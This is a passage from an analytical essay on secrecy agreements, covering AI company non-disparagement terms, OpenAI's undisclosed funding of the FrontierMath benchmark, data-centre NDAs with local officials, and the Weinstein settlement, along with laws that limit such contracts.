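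The rest of the clause can survive because of the words "in so far as". Suppose an engineer finds that a product gives dangerous medical advice and her managers ignore her. Section 43J would probably protect a report to the right regulator, and perhaps an interview. It would not protect her if she said on television that Google should stop working with armies, because disagreeing with a lawful policy does not reveal wrongdoing. Warnings about more distant AI risks are harder to classify. The statute covers dangers that are likely to occur, and an engineer might struggle to show that she reasonably believed such a danger was likely.

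Section 43J also does little against a clause that forbids disclosing an agreement's existence. Nanda's agreement already had an exception for protected disclosures that covered the whole agreement, so he could probably have mentioned his secret promise while reporting wrongdoing to a regulator. But signing a lawful agreement is not wrongdoing, and the exception would not have let him tell LessWrong readers that he had signed one.

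### A promise not to enforce

Anthropic promised not to enforce its old non-disparagement terms against people who raised concerns about safety. Nanda asked whether it would enforce them on other subjects. Anthropic released him personally, but he was still unsure how the terms applied to other signers. A signer who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying, for example, would have had to guess whether the company would count that as a safety concern.

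Anthropic allowed everyone who had signed to disclose that they had. OpenAI had done the reverse for the former employee from 2017. Anthropic's choice helps outsiders a lot, because even signers who are still bound can tell them that they are.

Google's assurance covers every subject, but it is a vaguer commitment. It describes how the company treats former employees and offers nothing to current ones, who may still fear discipline. English courts can stop a company from going back on a clear promise that someone has relied on, a doctrine called promissory estoppel. But a comment to a newspaper may not be clear enough, and a company can often restore its rights for the future by giving reasonable notice. A former engineer who criticised Google now might have a good defence, then lose it for anything she said once that notice took effect. Deleting the clause would prevent this, because Google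 would have no right left to restore.

A company's promise not to enforce the clause also does little for signers who want to keep their word, because they have still agreed to stay silent. The OpenAI signer who wanted to be known for keeping agreements would need to be released from the clause. Other employees may never hear of the promise or may not trust it, and some may give weight to the clause anyway, like the workers in Prescott and Starr's experiment.

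Google could release all its current and former staff from the clause with one short deed, a formal document whose promises English law enforces even if the company receives nothing in return. It would then not need to amend every old contract, which it could argue takes time. If Google never intends to use the clause, it would give up almost nothing by doing this. Inertia may explain why the clause was still there in November 2026, but this becomes less convincing the longer Google keeps the clause after its own staff have asked for its removal.

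## Contracts that hid an AI company's role: a mathematics benchmark and data centres

AI companies also put secrecy terms into contracts with outside organisations. These terms can hide a company's role in a test that ranks AI models, or in a building project that residents will live beside.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a set of mathematics problems that researchers use to compare AI models. The research institute Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems for it, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. Epoch kept the problems private because a model trained on them and their answers can score well without being able to solve similar ones. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, that solved about 25%, as Meyer (2025) recounts in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: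 OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Until that day, Epoch had not told the public that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has the solutions to all but a "holdout" set of 50. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give the problems to anyone else.

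OpenAI could therefore run the test privately as often as it liked, while its competitors could not. A developer can gain from this without training on the problems, for example by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. That may be true, but someone who saw the 25% score in December without knowing of the arrangement had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had used the benchmark this way.

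### What the paper's version history showed

Epoch had described the benchmark in a paper on arXiv, a site where researchers share work before a journal publishes it. The site keeps and dates every version of a paper. The first four versions did not mention OpenAI. In the fifth, posted about seven hours before the o3 presentation, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark.

Anyone comparing the versions could conclude that OpenAI had helped before the first one came out, since the benchmark already existed in November, and that Epoch had left this out of four versions. The date also suggested that a restriction had just ended, since authors who had forgotten a funder would be unlikely to remember on the day of that funder's product launch. But "support" could have meant money, advice or free use of a model, and readers could not tell from the new sentence who owned the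 problems or who could see them.

Version histories have the same strengths and limits elsewhere. They show when a statement appeared or vanished, so an author cannot credibly claim it was always there, but they rarely explain the change. They also do not help while a restriction holds, because a paper whose authors may not name a funder looks the same as one without a funder. Public archives provide similar records of ordinary web pages, but only those that someone happened to save.

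The rest came out in January 2025, when an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that the institute had not told the contributing mathematicians about OpenAI's funding. More than 60 people had helped to create the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Their NDAs covered only the problems. The contract with OpenAI bound Epoch but not the contributors, so any of them who worked out who the funder was could say so freely.

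### Two accounts of one contract

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing information about the funding source or the fact that OpenAI had access to much of the data. By his account, the mathematicians did not know because of the contract.

Epoch's later statement puts more of the responsibility on Epoch. Epoch wrote that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement *publicly*, but that the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The two accounts are compatible if Besiroglu meant that Epoch could not name the funder. He also wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, without naming it, so he evidently did not think the contract forbade this.

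Epoch could therefore have told every contributor, "An AI company is paying for this, and we can't name it." A mathematician could then have asked whether the sponsor would see her problems, demanded a higher fee or refused to take part. Some people charge a research institute less than they would charge OpenAI, and some would not want to help an AI company improve its models for any fee.

It is less clear whether Epoch could have named OpenAI to contributors in confidence. The later statement mentions only public disclosure, and Epoch could have extended the contributors' NDAs to cover the name, but Besiroglu describes a broader prohibition. Settling this would require the wording of the contract rather than one party's summary of it.

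Besiroglu also said that the contract had kept OpenAI's access to the data secret. The later statement says only that when Epoch announced the partnership in December, it did not clarify who owned the problems or could see them. If OpenAI's permission covered those facts, Epoch chose to withhold them for another month.

Besiroglu's first explanation contained at least one mistake. He wrote that OpenAI had not seen the holdout set and that Epoch could use it to verify OpenAI's results. Epoch had not finished the set, and it planned to give OpenAI the problems in it, though not the solutions. He also wrote that OpenAI had promised not to train on the material, but the promise was only verbal. His post was probably an honest attempt to explain a contract quickly, but such explanations are unreliable on details.

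Epoch asked for permission before the November launch but received it only ahead of the o3 presentation. Meyer writes that OpenAI "apparently instructed" Epoch to tell nobody until then. Under a clause that requires consent, however, OpenAI did not need to give an instruction, because Epoch remained bound for as long as OpenAI did not answer.

Epoch AI's scores page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The page also links to the old version and has a public changelog, which records that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026.

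### Data centres under code names

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers and need land, electricity and often water. A developer usually approaches local officials while it is still comparing sites, and often asks them to sign an NDA first. Residents may then learn of the project only after officials have agreed to it.

Nobody has a national count of data centre NDAs, but several partial counts found them in most of the projects examined. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed over 30 proposals in 14 states. In a majority, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies, which can hide who is behind a project. In Virginia, the sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 projects, according to Michigan Public's *Tech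 companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). In Wisconsin, four of seven major projects had them, Wisconsin Public Radio reported in *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026). These counts could include only projects that had become public, so they would miss any that a developer took elsewhere and local officials never disclosed.

The town of Boyce in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, has about 1,000 people. In December 2024 members of the state's economic development agency signed NDAs with Applied Digital, a data-centre developer from Dallas. At least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the local development board that negotiated the deal also signed. The contracts referred to "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". Residents heard rumours in late 2025, but officials either did not answer their questions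 or told them the details were confidential. The board approved the project on 23 April 2026, in a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. The $3.6 billion campus will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase, enough for roughly 200,000 homes on a summer day. People in the crowd shouted "They signed an NDA!" at a town hall in June after officials admitted they would not release an environmental study.

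Route Fifty (2025) reported that planning documents in Hermantown, Minnesota, referred to a proposed data centre as "Project Loon", and that the company that would use the site was still secret when the project reached the permitting stage. One company often builds a data centre for another to use. The developer may name itself but keep its future tenant secret, so an AI company can stay hidden without signing anything with the town.

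Officials and developers give several reasons for the agreements. In the article carried by Michigan Public, Susan Bourgeois, head of Louisiana's economic development agency, argues that companies would not share their plans without NDAs and that the agreements bring more people into the discussions. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, cites securities law. His company is publicly traded, so news of a possible campus could move its share price, and an NDA is a warning to officials not to trade on the news or pass it on. In Saxena's *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (2026), a consultant who works with developers says secrecy keeps competing towns from learning which properties a developer is considering.

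Cummins's argument is the best of these, because the existence of talks can be sensitive for a listed company. But it supports hiding the company's name for a limited time, not the NDA's existence, since an official who said, "I have signed an NDA about a possible project", would give a share trader very little to act on. The claim that deals cannot happen without NDAs is too strong. In West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, the parish president refused to use them, and officials posted the land appraisals, the power and water agreements and the signed deal online. A $10 billion data centre is under construction there. Residents can look up what the parish agreed to, though they still worry about water, noise and tax breaks.

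### Agreements that hide themselves

Most descriptions of these NDAs do not make clear whether an official may admit to signing one. The Frontier, an Oklahoma news organisation, published the terms of five agreements from four cities in the state. Three of the five agreements include the agreement itself in what must be kept confidential.

| City and developer | Signed | Project made public | Does the NDA hide itself? |
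|---|---|---|---|
| Claremore, Beale Infrastructure | February 2024 | January 2026 | Yes |
| Coweta, Beale Infrastructure | May 2024 | October 2025 | Yes |
| Coweta, Beale Infrastructure | September 2025 | October 2025 | Yes, along with the fact that any talks are taking place |
| Yukon, Beltline | May 2025 | August 2025 | No such term listed |
| Sand Springs, Google | October 2025 | November 2025 | No such term listed |

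All three self-concealing agreements came from one developer, which signed the first two under an earlier name, IPI Management. They are therefore weak evidence of how common such terms are elsewhere, but they show that such a term can last more than a year. Almost two years passed between the signing and the announcement in Claremore, and 17 months in Coweta.

Coweta's second agreement is the strictest. It barred the mayor and vice-mayor from disclosing that anyone was investigating or discussing a possible deal, or even that the developer had asked them for information. If a resident had asked whether the city was talking to a data-centre company, they could not have confirmed it. Even "I can't discuss that" would have been risky, because it suggests there is something to discuss.

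Saxena reports that residents in many places have started asking officials at public meetings whether they have signed an NDA. The question is useful because an official who is not bound by one can freely say no. Suppose that nine in ten unbound officials would do so, and that the share of officials who are bound matches the share of projects with NDAs in the Virginia survey, about 81%. By the formula for silent people, an official who avoids the question then has about a 98% probability of being bound. The figure is only illustrative, since Bonds counted projects rather than officials, but the calculation shows why asking directly in public is more informative than waiting for someone to volunteer the answer.

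### Asking for the contract instead of the official

Former OpenAI employees kept their exit agreements in private files, so outsiders had to wait for a leak. But when a mayor signs an NDA as part of her job, her city usually holds a copy, and in the United States that copy is normally a public record. Journalists can request every NDA the mayor has signed since a given date, without knowing the project's code name or whether any agreement exists. The law then requires the city to look for them, even if the mayor has promised never to mention the agreement.

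Reporters from the Gulf States Newsroom and Type Investigations used records requests to find at least 54 NDAs that elected officials in Louisiana had signed since early 2024, for data centres and other projects. Such requests also produced the documents from Rapides Parish, with their code names and signatures.

A city generally cannot avoid a public-records law by promising secrecy. The legislature decides which records are exempt, and officials cannot add an exemption by contract. Otherwise, an agency could hide any document by signing an NDA. Existing exemptions still apply and often protect trade secrets, so a city might have to release an agreement and a list of tax breaks but could black out an engineering design. Google's contract with Sand Springs acknowledges that the information is subject to the Oklahoma Open Records Act. It also requires the city to tell Google when someone asks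 for records, which gives the company a chance to argue that an exemption applies.

An NDA that does not mention the records law is still subject to it, but officials may not know this, or may fear that the developer will sue. Some attorneys have called such agreements with Oklahoma officials unenforceable, according to The Frontier, and an assistant district attorney in Wagoner County cautioned officials against signing them. Until their own lawyers tell them that the records law still applies, officials may reject a valid request and leave the requester to go to court.

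Some officials also leave less for outsiders to find. The Frontier reports that officials in some Oklahoma cities arranged one-on-one briefings to avoid the rules on public meetings, which generally apply only when enough members of a body gather. The first Coweta agreement requires the city to destroy confidential information if the developer asks, although laws on keeping public records may forbid this. If an agreement is with a shell company, a successful records request may reveal that an official is bound by it without revealing whose project it is.

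### Bans, pledges and publication rules

By August 2026, lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills against data-centre NDAs, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). Business groups opposed the bills. In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned such NDAs at the agencies he oversees.

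A ban that covered only elected officials would have missed most of the five Oklahoma agreements, because city managers, who are employees, signed four of them, at least one jointly with another official. The title of a bill in the Minnesota Legislature mentions only elected officials, but its definitions include anyone who works for a city, county or town.

The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026), a bill that did not pass, would have voided such agreements and required their publication. Publication would probably have mattered more, because officials, like the workers Prescott and Starr studied, may still give weight to a void agreement. Once the agreement is public, residents know why an official is silent, whether or not she believes it binds her. The campaign group Public Citizen also wants states to require officials to report any data-centre NDA they have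 already signed.

Local governments can act without waiting for a state law. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, points to Big Rapids Township in Michigan, where the board forbade officials and employees to sign NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding. In Pima County, Arizona, all NDAs expire 90 days before a public body votes on a project, and the county must then disclose the details. Under that rule, people in Boyce would have had the details of Project Lightning by 23 January 2026. The rule also meets most of the developers' objections, because they can still compare sites in private until the NDAs expire.

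Three large companies have promised to stop using these NDAs with local governments. Microsoft made its pledge in March 2026, after five communities in Wisconsin had signed them. Amazon followed in October, days after Democrats on a congressional committee questioned the practice. OpenAI joined them in the week of the November elections, but kept narrow protections for confidential business information. Saxena notes that the pledges do not always cover agreements signed by partners or contractors. One OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements between OpenAI's partners and a state agency. An AI company can keep such a pledge while a developer hides the company's name, so a useful pledge would cover everyone who negotiates on the company's behalf.

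### What outside assessors may publish

AI developers have begun to give outside assessors much more access than Epoch had, and these contracts too determine what the public can learn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, where Beth Barnes works, was getting access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish all the relevant information itself because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

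In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

A redaction misleads readers less if the assessor is allowed to disclose it. Readers who see "Anthropic required us to remove a figure here" know that something is missing and can ask why. If the assessor has to rewrite the paragraph to hide the removal, the redaction works like an existence gag.

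METR has been able to report a gap of this kind at least once. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report saying that AI had sped up its own research by a large amount, but by less than a factor of two. METR had read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

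The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but sounded much more reassuring than the private report. Brinsa objects that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence. The complaint is fair, but METR did disclose that Anthropic had withheld something and roughly what difference it made. One episode does not show that an assessor may always do this. A contractual right to mark every redaction would matter most when a finding embarrasses the company.

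An assessor may also hesitate to use such a right. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, which removes the pressure that OpenAI put on its departing staff. But an assessor still depends on the company for access, which the company can decline to renew. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, in a dispute partly over communication with METR, suggests that staff cannot easily fill the gaps either.

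Delays are harder to notice than redactions. OpenAI's contract with Epoch in effect delayed the news of OpenAI's role by six weeks, until the company had a record score to announce. If a company asks an assessor to postpone a report and the assessor may not mention the request, outsiders will assume that the work is taking a long time. Assessors could guard against this by announcing at the start when they expect to publish. If the date passed without a report, journalists could ask why, without the assessor having disclosed anything confidential.

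### Credit for admitting a restriction

One public ranking already rewards companies for disclosing that a restriction exists. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) helps to run, scores AI developers on how much they reveal about their models. One indicator in the 2025 edition covers how a developer pays for the data it licenses. The developer earns the point by describing the payments or by saying that its contracts forbid it to do so. In the example answer in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a developer explains how it pays supplier A and says that its contracts with B and C prohibit disclosure. Readers learn that the contracts with B and C exist and that they are the reason the developer doesn't describe those payments.

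A developer whose contracts require only the payments to be secret can earn this point with one sentence admitting the restriction. If every such developer did so, silence would mean that a company either preferred not to answer or could not admit to the restriction. OpenAI disclosed nothing on this indicator and scored zero. That is weak evidence of a hidden contract, because OpenAI left most questions unanswered and earned only one of the first 28 points in the index.

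The rule gives a developer that reports a secrecy clause the same credit as one that reports what it pays, so a company could ask its suppliers for secrecy without hurting its ranking. Recording the two kinds of answer separately and asking developers which side wanted the clause could discourage this.

Publishers of research could adopt a similar rule for funding, requiring authors to name everyone who paid for the work or state that a contract prevents them from naming a funder. Epoch could then have published with them only if its contract with OpenAI allowed that statement, so Epoch would have had a reason to negotiate for that permission before any mathematician wrote a problem.

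## Confidential settlements

In a confidential settlement, one side drops a legal claim, the other usually pays, and one or both promise to keep quiet about it. These agreements often hide an accusation, whereas Epoch's contract hid who had paid for a benchmark. The secrecy may do the most harm to people who never see the contract, such as the next person to work for the accused man.

### The Miramax agreement

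Zelda Perkins worked in London as an assistant to Harvey Weinstein, co-founder of the film company Miramax. She resigned in 1998, aged 24, after a new colleague said that Weinstein had tried to rape her during the Venice film festival. Weinstein has denied all allegations of non-consensual sex. The two women wanted to prosecute, but their lawyers advised them that they had no realistic chance and could only claim damages, Perkins told British MPs in March 2018 in *Written submission from Zelda Perkins*. They signed a settlement on 23 October 1998, according to Legal Business' *Draining the swamp* (2018), and received £125,000 each.

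The contract controlled almost every conversation Perkins could have about what had happened. The table is based on her evidence and on clause 6(a), which the legal scholar Richard Moorhead quotes in *Professional Ethics and NDAs*.

| Person | Could Perkins tell them? |
|---|---|
| Friends, family, former colleagues | No |
| The colleague who signed with her | No, not even in private |
| A doctor or therapist | Only after they signed an NDA, and she had to try not to name Weinstein or Miramax |
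| A new lawyer | Only after the lawyer signed an NDA that satisfied Miramax |
| An accountant or the tax authority | Only after they signed an NDA |
| Police and courts | Only if legal process required it, normally after 48 hours' notice to Weinstein's lawyers |

Only five pages of the agreement are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether another clause expressly forbade the women to admit signing it. Perkins behaved as if one did. She told MPs in the Women and Equalities Committee's *Sexual Harassment in the Workplace* (2018) that her lawyer had never seen an agreement like it, and that she understood from the advice that she "could not ever say anything about anything to anybody". During the negotiations, Weinstein's lawyers tried to make her name everyone she had told anything, even just that the two sides were negotiating. She refused, and the final contract described these people without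 naming them.

In job interviews she could say that she had worked at Miramax and had not had an affair with Weinstein, but she could not explain why she had left. Interviewers who had heard the rumours so had no reason to connect her evasiveness with a contract, and she never got another job in the British film industry.

Perkins was also not allowed to keep a copy. Her own lawyers held it in a safe, with a note reading "this must not walk". Such a ban was rare even among strict settlements: Legal Business cites a survey with 464 responses from employment lawyers, of whom fewer than 1% confirmed that they had ever advised on one. Someone who cannot reread her contract has to obey the strictest version she remembers. Perkins thought she would probably go to jail if she broke hers. Her colleague saw a counsellor but never discussed the events, although the contract allowed it once the counsellor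 had signed an NDA.

Perkins pointed out that the agreement did not specifically forbid her to speak to the police, but Moorhead thinks clause 6(a) had that effect. It allowed disclosure without written consent from Weinstein or his brother only when legal process required it, and the police normally rely on witnesses who come forward voluntarily. A woman suing Weinstein could have summoned Perkins to court, but she would first have had to know that Perkins had something to say. Moorhead adds that a summons might have suggested that Perkins had already broken the contract. Mark Mansell, the lawyer who drafted it for Weinstein's side, told MPs that he did not believe the provision would have prevented her from taking part in a criminal case. He said that it required certain steps and that today he would make the exception clearer.

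Secrecy also weakened the promises that Perkins won in return. Weinstein had to see a therapist, and Miramax had to appoint three people to handle complaints. If he settled another harassment claim within two years, Miramax had to tell its parent company, Disney, or dismiss him. But another settlement would probably have been as secret as hers, so Perkins had little chance of learning of it. She had a right to check on the company for three years but gave up after about one.

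### How the agreement came to light

The first public sign came in October 2017, when The New York Times reported that Weinstein had reached at least eight settlements with women, citing two officials at his company who spoke anonymously. Its list included "an assistant in London in 1998". Readers learned that a settlement existed, but not whom it was with or what its terms were.

Later that month, Perkins identified herself in an interview with the Financial Times and announced that she wanted to break her agreement publicly. The BBC's *Harvey Weinstein* noted that she might have to repay the settlement and pay damages and legal fees. She had asked a lawyer to find the contract before the interview, but the search was slow and she went ahead without it.

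Farrow (2017), in *Harvey Weinstein's Secret Settlements*, found that the money had come from the personal bank account of Weinstein's brother Bob, which helped to hide it from executives at Miramax and Disney. A search of the company's accounts for unexplained payments would probably have missed it. By then Perkins had obtained a few pages of the agreement, but the law firms on both sides still refused to give her the rest. When MPs asked for the document in 2018, Weinstein would not consent to its release, so they published an extract that Perkins had supplied.

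A disciplinary tribunal later found that Mansell had a case to answer over the agreement but halted the proceedings because of his health, according to Legal Futures' *Prosecution of A&O partner over Weinstein NDA stayed*. It therefore never decided whether a lawyer may properly draft such a contract.

### When a court refuses to enforce silence

If Weinstein had sued Perkins for breaking the agreement, she could have argued that enforcing it would be against public policy. English judges have their own rules on this, but the American rules are easier to follow because the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has written them down in section 178 of its *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. The *Restatement* is not a statute, but American courts often rely on it.

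Under section 178, a court refuses to enforce a promise if legislation makes it unenforceable, or if the public policy it offends *clearly* outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In a close case, the court therefore enforces the promise of silence. The interest in enforcement depends on what the parties were justified in expecting, what someone would forfeit if the promise failed, and any special public interest in upholding it. The policy against enforcement counts for more if statutes or earlier cases strongly support it, if refusing to enforce the promise would advance it, and if the promise is closely connected to serious or deliberate misconduct.

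This test would give different results for different parts of the Miramax agreement. Weinstein paid for silence and expected it, but nobody is justified in expecting to control what a witness tells the police. The law against rape is about as strong a policy as a court could find, and the limits on talking to the police bear directly on the alleged crime, so a court would very probably strike them out. It might well uphold a promise to hide the sum, since disclosing it would not warn anyone of danger. A ban on newspaper interviews falls between the two. An interview would warn other employees, but a judge might reply that Perkins could have warned them by going to the police. Garfield (1998), who applied the Restatement's test to contracts of silence, finds powerful arguments for enforcing those that cover trade secrets, because the law itself protects such secrets.

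An existence gag should be weighed separately from a contract's other secrecy terms. The payer has some interest in one, because people who learn of a settlement will guess at the reason for it. But the gag also keeps other victims from finding a witness, and it leads everyone else to misread the silence of the victim who settled. If the contract already hides the facts and the sum, the gag gives the payer little more legitimate privacy and adds considerably to the harm.

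Public policy is usually a defence, so a court considers it only after someone has broken the contract and been sued. A payer who expects to lose has good reason not to sue, since the case would publicise what he paid to hide. Other signers then never get a ruling that they are free to speak.

In *Hushing Contracts*, Hoffman and Lampmann (2019) argue that courts should generally refuse to enforce agreements that hide sexual wrongdoing, especially when an organisation created them. They think the public policy defence should deal with externalities, meaning the harm a bargain does to people outside it. Suppose silence is worth £100,000 to an employer and a victim would accept £40,000 for it. Any price in between leaves both better off, by £60,000 in total. But if the silence exposes later employees to harm worth £150,000, the bargain does £90,000 more harm than good, and those employees had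 no say in it.

Repeat settlements make this harm worse, because each victim may think she is the only one. Ambra Battilana Gutierrez, a model who signed a million-dollar agreement with Weinstein in 2015, told Farrow she wished she had known about earlier, similar allegations against Weinstein. She felt guilty when she learned of them.

### The case for letting victims sell their silence

A victim who cannot promise silence has less to offer, so she may receive less money. Perkins's experience supports this. Her lawyers told her to expect at most a year's salary, about £20,000. She asked for more than six times as much, and Weinstein's side agreed within 48 hours, then spent the next week arguing over the conditions. Someone connected to her original legal team told Legal Business that without the harsh terms the women "would have got peanuts".

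But some defendants seem willing to pay a substantial amount simply to avoid a lawsuit. Farrow reports that the actress Rose McGowan had received $100,000 from Weinstein in an earlier settlement, which included a promise not to sue but no promise of secrecy. Her claim was different from Perkins's, so the difference between the two sums does not show the price of silence.

Some victims also want privacy for themselves. Gloria Allred, a lawyer whose firm has represented thousands of people in confidential settlements, told Farrow that some clients don't want their parents, friends or community to know. BC Law Magazine's *Silencing the Victim* (2019) opposes a complete ban for this reason. It proposes instead that judges examine each contract for duress, conflict with public policy and terms too one-sided to enforce.

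The argument from privacy supports requiring the employer to protect the victim's name, but not binding the victim, who can keep quiet without promising to. The argument from money is harder to answer, because a ban stops her from selling her silence at a time when she may have lost her job. Hoffman and Lampmann's reasoning implies that part of the value of that silence was never hers to sell, since the employer was also paying to keep later victims uninformed. That is a fair reply on behalf of the public, but it does little for a victim who needs the money now.

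One compromise is to allow secrecy only when the victim asks for it. An employer can get around this by hinting that its best offer depends on her requesting secrecy.

### What the statutes leave hidden

Legislatures can decide in advance which secrecy clauses are enforceable, so that a signer does not have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether hers is. At least sixteen American states have restricted secret settlements, according to a Stanford report, *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026). The laws differ in which agreements they cover, and few were written with clauses that hide a settlement's existence in mind.

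| Law | Agreements covered | What the parties can still hide | Does it reach an existence gag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1001 | Settlements of harassment or discrimination claims already filed with a court or agency | The sum, and the claimant's identity if she asks | Unclear |
| California, Silenced No More Act | Exit agreements, with an exception for many negotiated settlements | The sum, and matters unrelated to unlawful acts at work | Unclear |
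| Washington State, Silenced No More Act | Agreements between employers and employees | The sum | Yes, expressly |
| Federal Speak Out Act | Promises made before a dispute over sexual assault or harassment | Anything covered by a promise made in a later settlement | Yes, but not in a settlement |
| UK, section 202A | Agreements between employers and workers | Other subjects, and whatever an "excepted agreement" covers | Possibly |

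Since 2019, section 1001 of California's Code of Civil Procedure has voided settlement terms that restrict disclosure of "factual information related to a claim". At first it covered only claims of sexual misconduct or sex discrimination. In 2022, the Silenced No More Act extended it to other kinds of workplace harassment and discrimination, and added a separate rule for exit agreements.

A contract like Perkins's might fall outside both rules. Section 1001 would not apply because she never filed a claim with a court or agency. The rule on exit agreements exempts a negotiated settlement of a claim that the employee raised through her employer's internal complaint process. Perkins had reported Weinstein to her superior, so Miramax could have argued that the exemption covered her settlement. California therefore gives the least protection in disputes that never reach a court or agency, where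 outsiders also have the least evidence because there is no public file.

It is unclear whether the fact of a settlement counts as "factual information related to a claim". The section expressly lets the parties hide the sum, which suggests that lawmakers did not expect them to hide everything else about the deal. Even if a clause hiding the settlement's existence were enforceable, it would do less damage than usual, because a woman who is free to describe what her manager did can warn her colleagues without mentioning that he paid her.

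Washington's law expressly protects disclosure of a settlement's existence, as well as the conduct behind it, if the employee reasonably believed that the conduct was illegal. Examples of such conduct include discrimination, wage violations and sexual assault.

Congress used similar words in the Speak Out Act of 2022, which defines a nondisclosure clause to include a promise not to discuss "the existence of a settlement involving conduct". But the Act only stops courts from enforcing promises made before the dispute arose. It would help an employee whose first-day paperwork forbade her to mention any future harassment. Perkins signed after the dispute had begun, as nearly everyone who settles does, so the Act would not help an American in her position.

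Britain is about to adopt a wider rule. Section 202A, which the Employment Rights Act 2025 adds to the Employment Rights Act 1996, will void any term that stops a worker from making allegations about harassment or discrimination, or about her employer's response (Owens, 2026, *Victims of Workplace Abuse Will No Longer Be Silenced*). On 25 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced tighter laws on NDAs after scandals involving well-known entertainers (Mahmood, 2026, *Andy Burnham pledges crackdown on use of NDAs to 'silence' victims*). The workplace reforms will take effect in January, according to Jones (2026, *Young women should not meet adults alone at work, says Phillipson*). The MP Layla Moran, who had asked Burnham to act a week earlier, writes that he also promised plans next year to protect freelancers, whom the workplace ban may miss (2026, *NDAs must never be used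 to silence victims*).

The words about the employer's response may apply to a clause that forbids disclosing the contract's existence. If a company answers a complaint by paying the worker to keep quiet, the payment and the contract are arguably part of its response, and she could reveal both. But ministers accept that some workers want confidentiality, and a statement to the UK Parliament in April 2026 explained that regulations would set conditions under which an "excepted agreement" remains valid. The worker could still talk to certain people, such as the police or a doctor. Unless the regulations also let her tell everyone else that she has such an agreement, her silence will still mislead them.

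Google DeepMind's London staff still depend on section 43J, the rule on protected disclosures, to criticise military contracts or warn about AI. Section 202A will not help them do either.

### Measuring what people had not said

When a law frees many people from these contracts at once, researchers can compare the number of complaints before and after to estimate how many the contracts had suppressed. They don't need to ask anyone to admit to signing a contract. If the law has not changed how employers behave, the extra complaints are ones that people would otherwise have kept to themselves.

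Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) did this in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, using millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers. California, New Jersey and Illinois had forbidden firms to use NDAs to conceal illegal conduct at work. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises what changed afterwards:

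| Measure | Change after the laws |
|---|---|
| Mentions of harassment | Up 24% |
| Length of the "Cons" section | Up about 8% |
| Length of the "Pros" section | No change |
| Advice to management | Up 6% |
| Average employer rating | Down about 6% |

Two details count against attributing the change to the #MeToo movement, which made people everywhere more willing to discuss harassment. Negative information increased particularly in industries where NDAs are more common, as one would expect if the contracts had been suppressing it. Ratings also fell mainly at firms that already had low ones, widening the gap between high-rated and low-rated firms. Reviewers hid less about their own identity too, presumably because they were less afraid of retaliation. The team's 2022 working paper, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, had found a similar fall in ratings, about 5%, and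 a rise in complaints to federal agencies, where workers have more at stake than in an online review.

The 24% figure gives a rough estimate of the missing speech. For every 100 mentions of harassment before the laws, there would have been 124 without the restrictions, so 24 of the 124, or about 19%, were missing. This average includes reviewers who had signed nothing. As before, p is the share of people who are bound, and d is the share of their complaints that the contracts suppress. If bound and free workers have as much to complain about as each other, the missing share is p × d. With p = 0.6, d is 0.19/0.6, so on these assumptions signers were withholding about 32% of their complaints.

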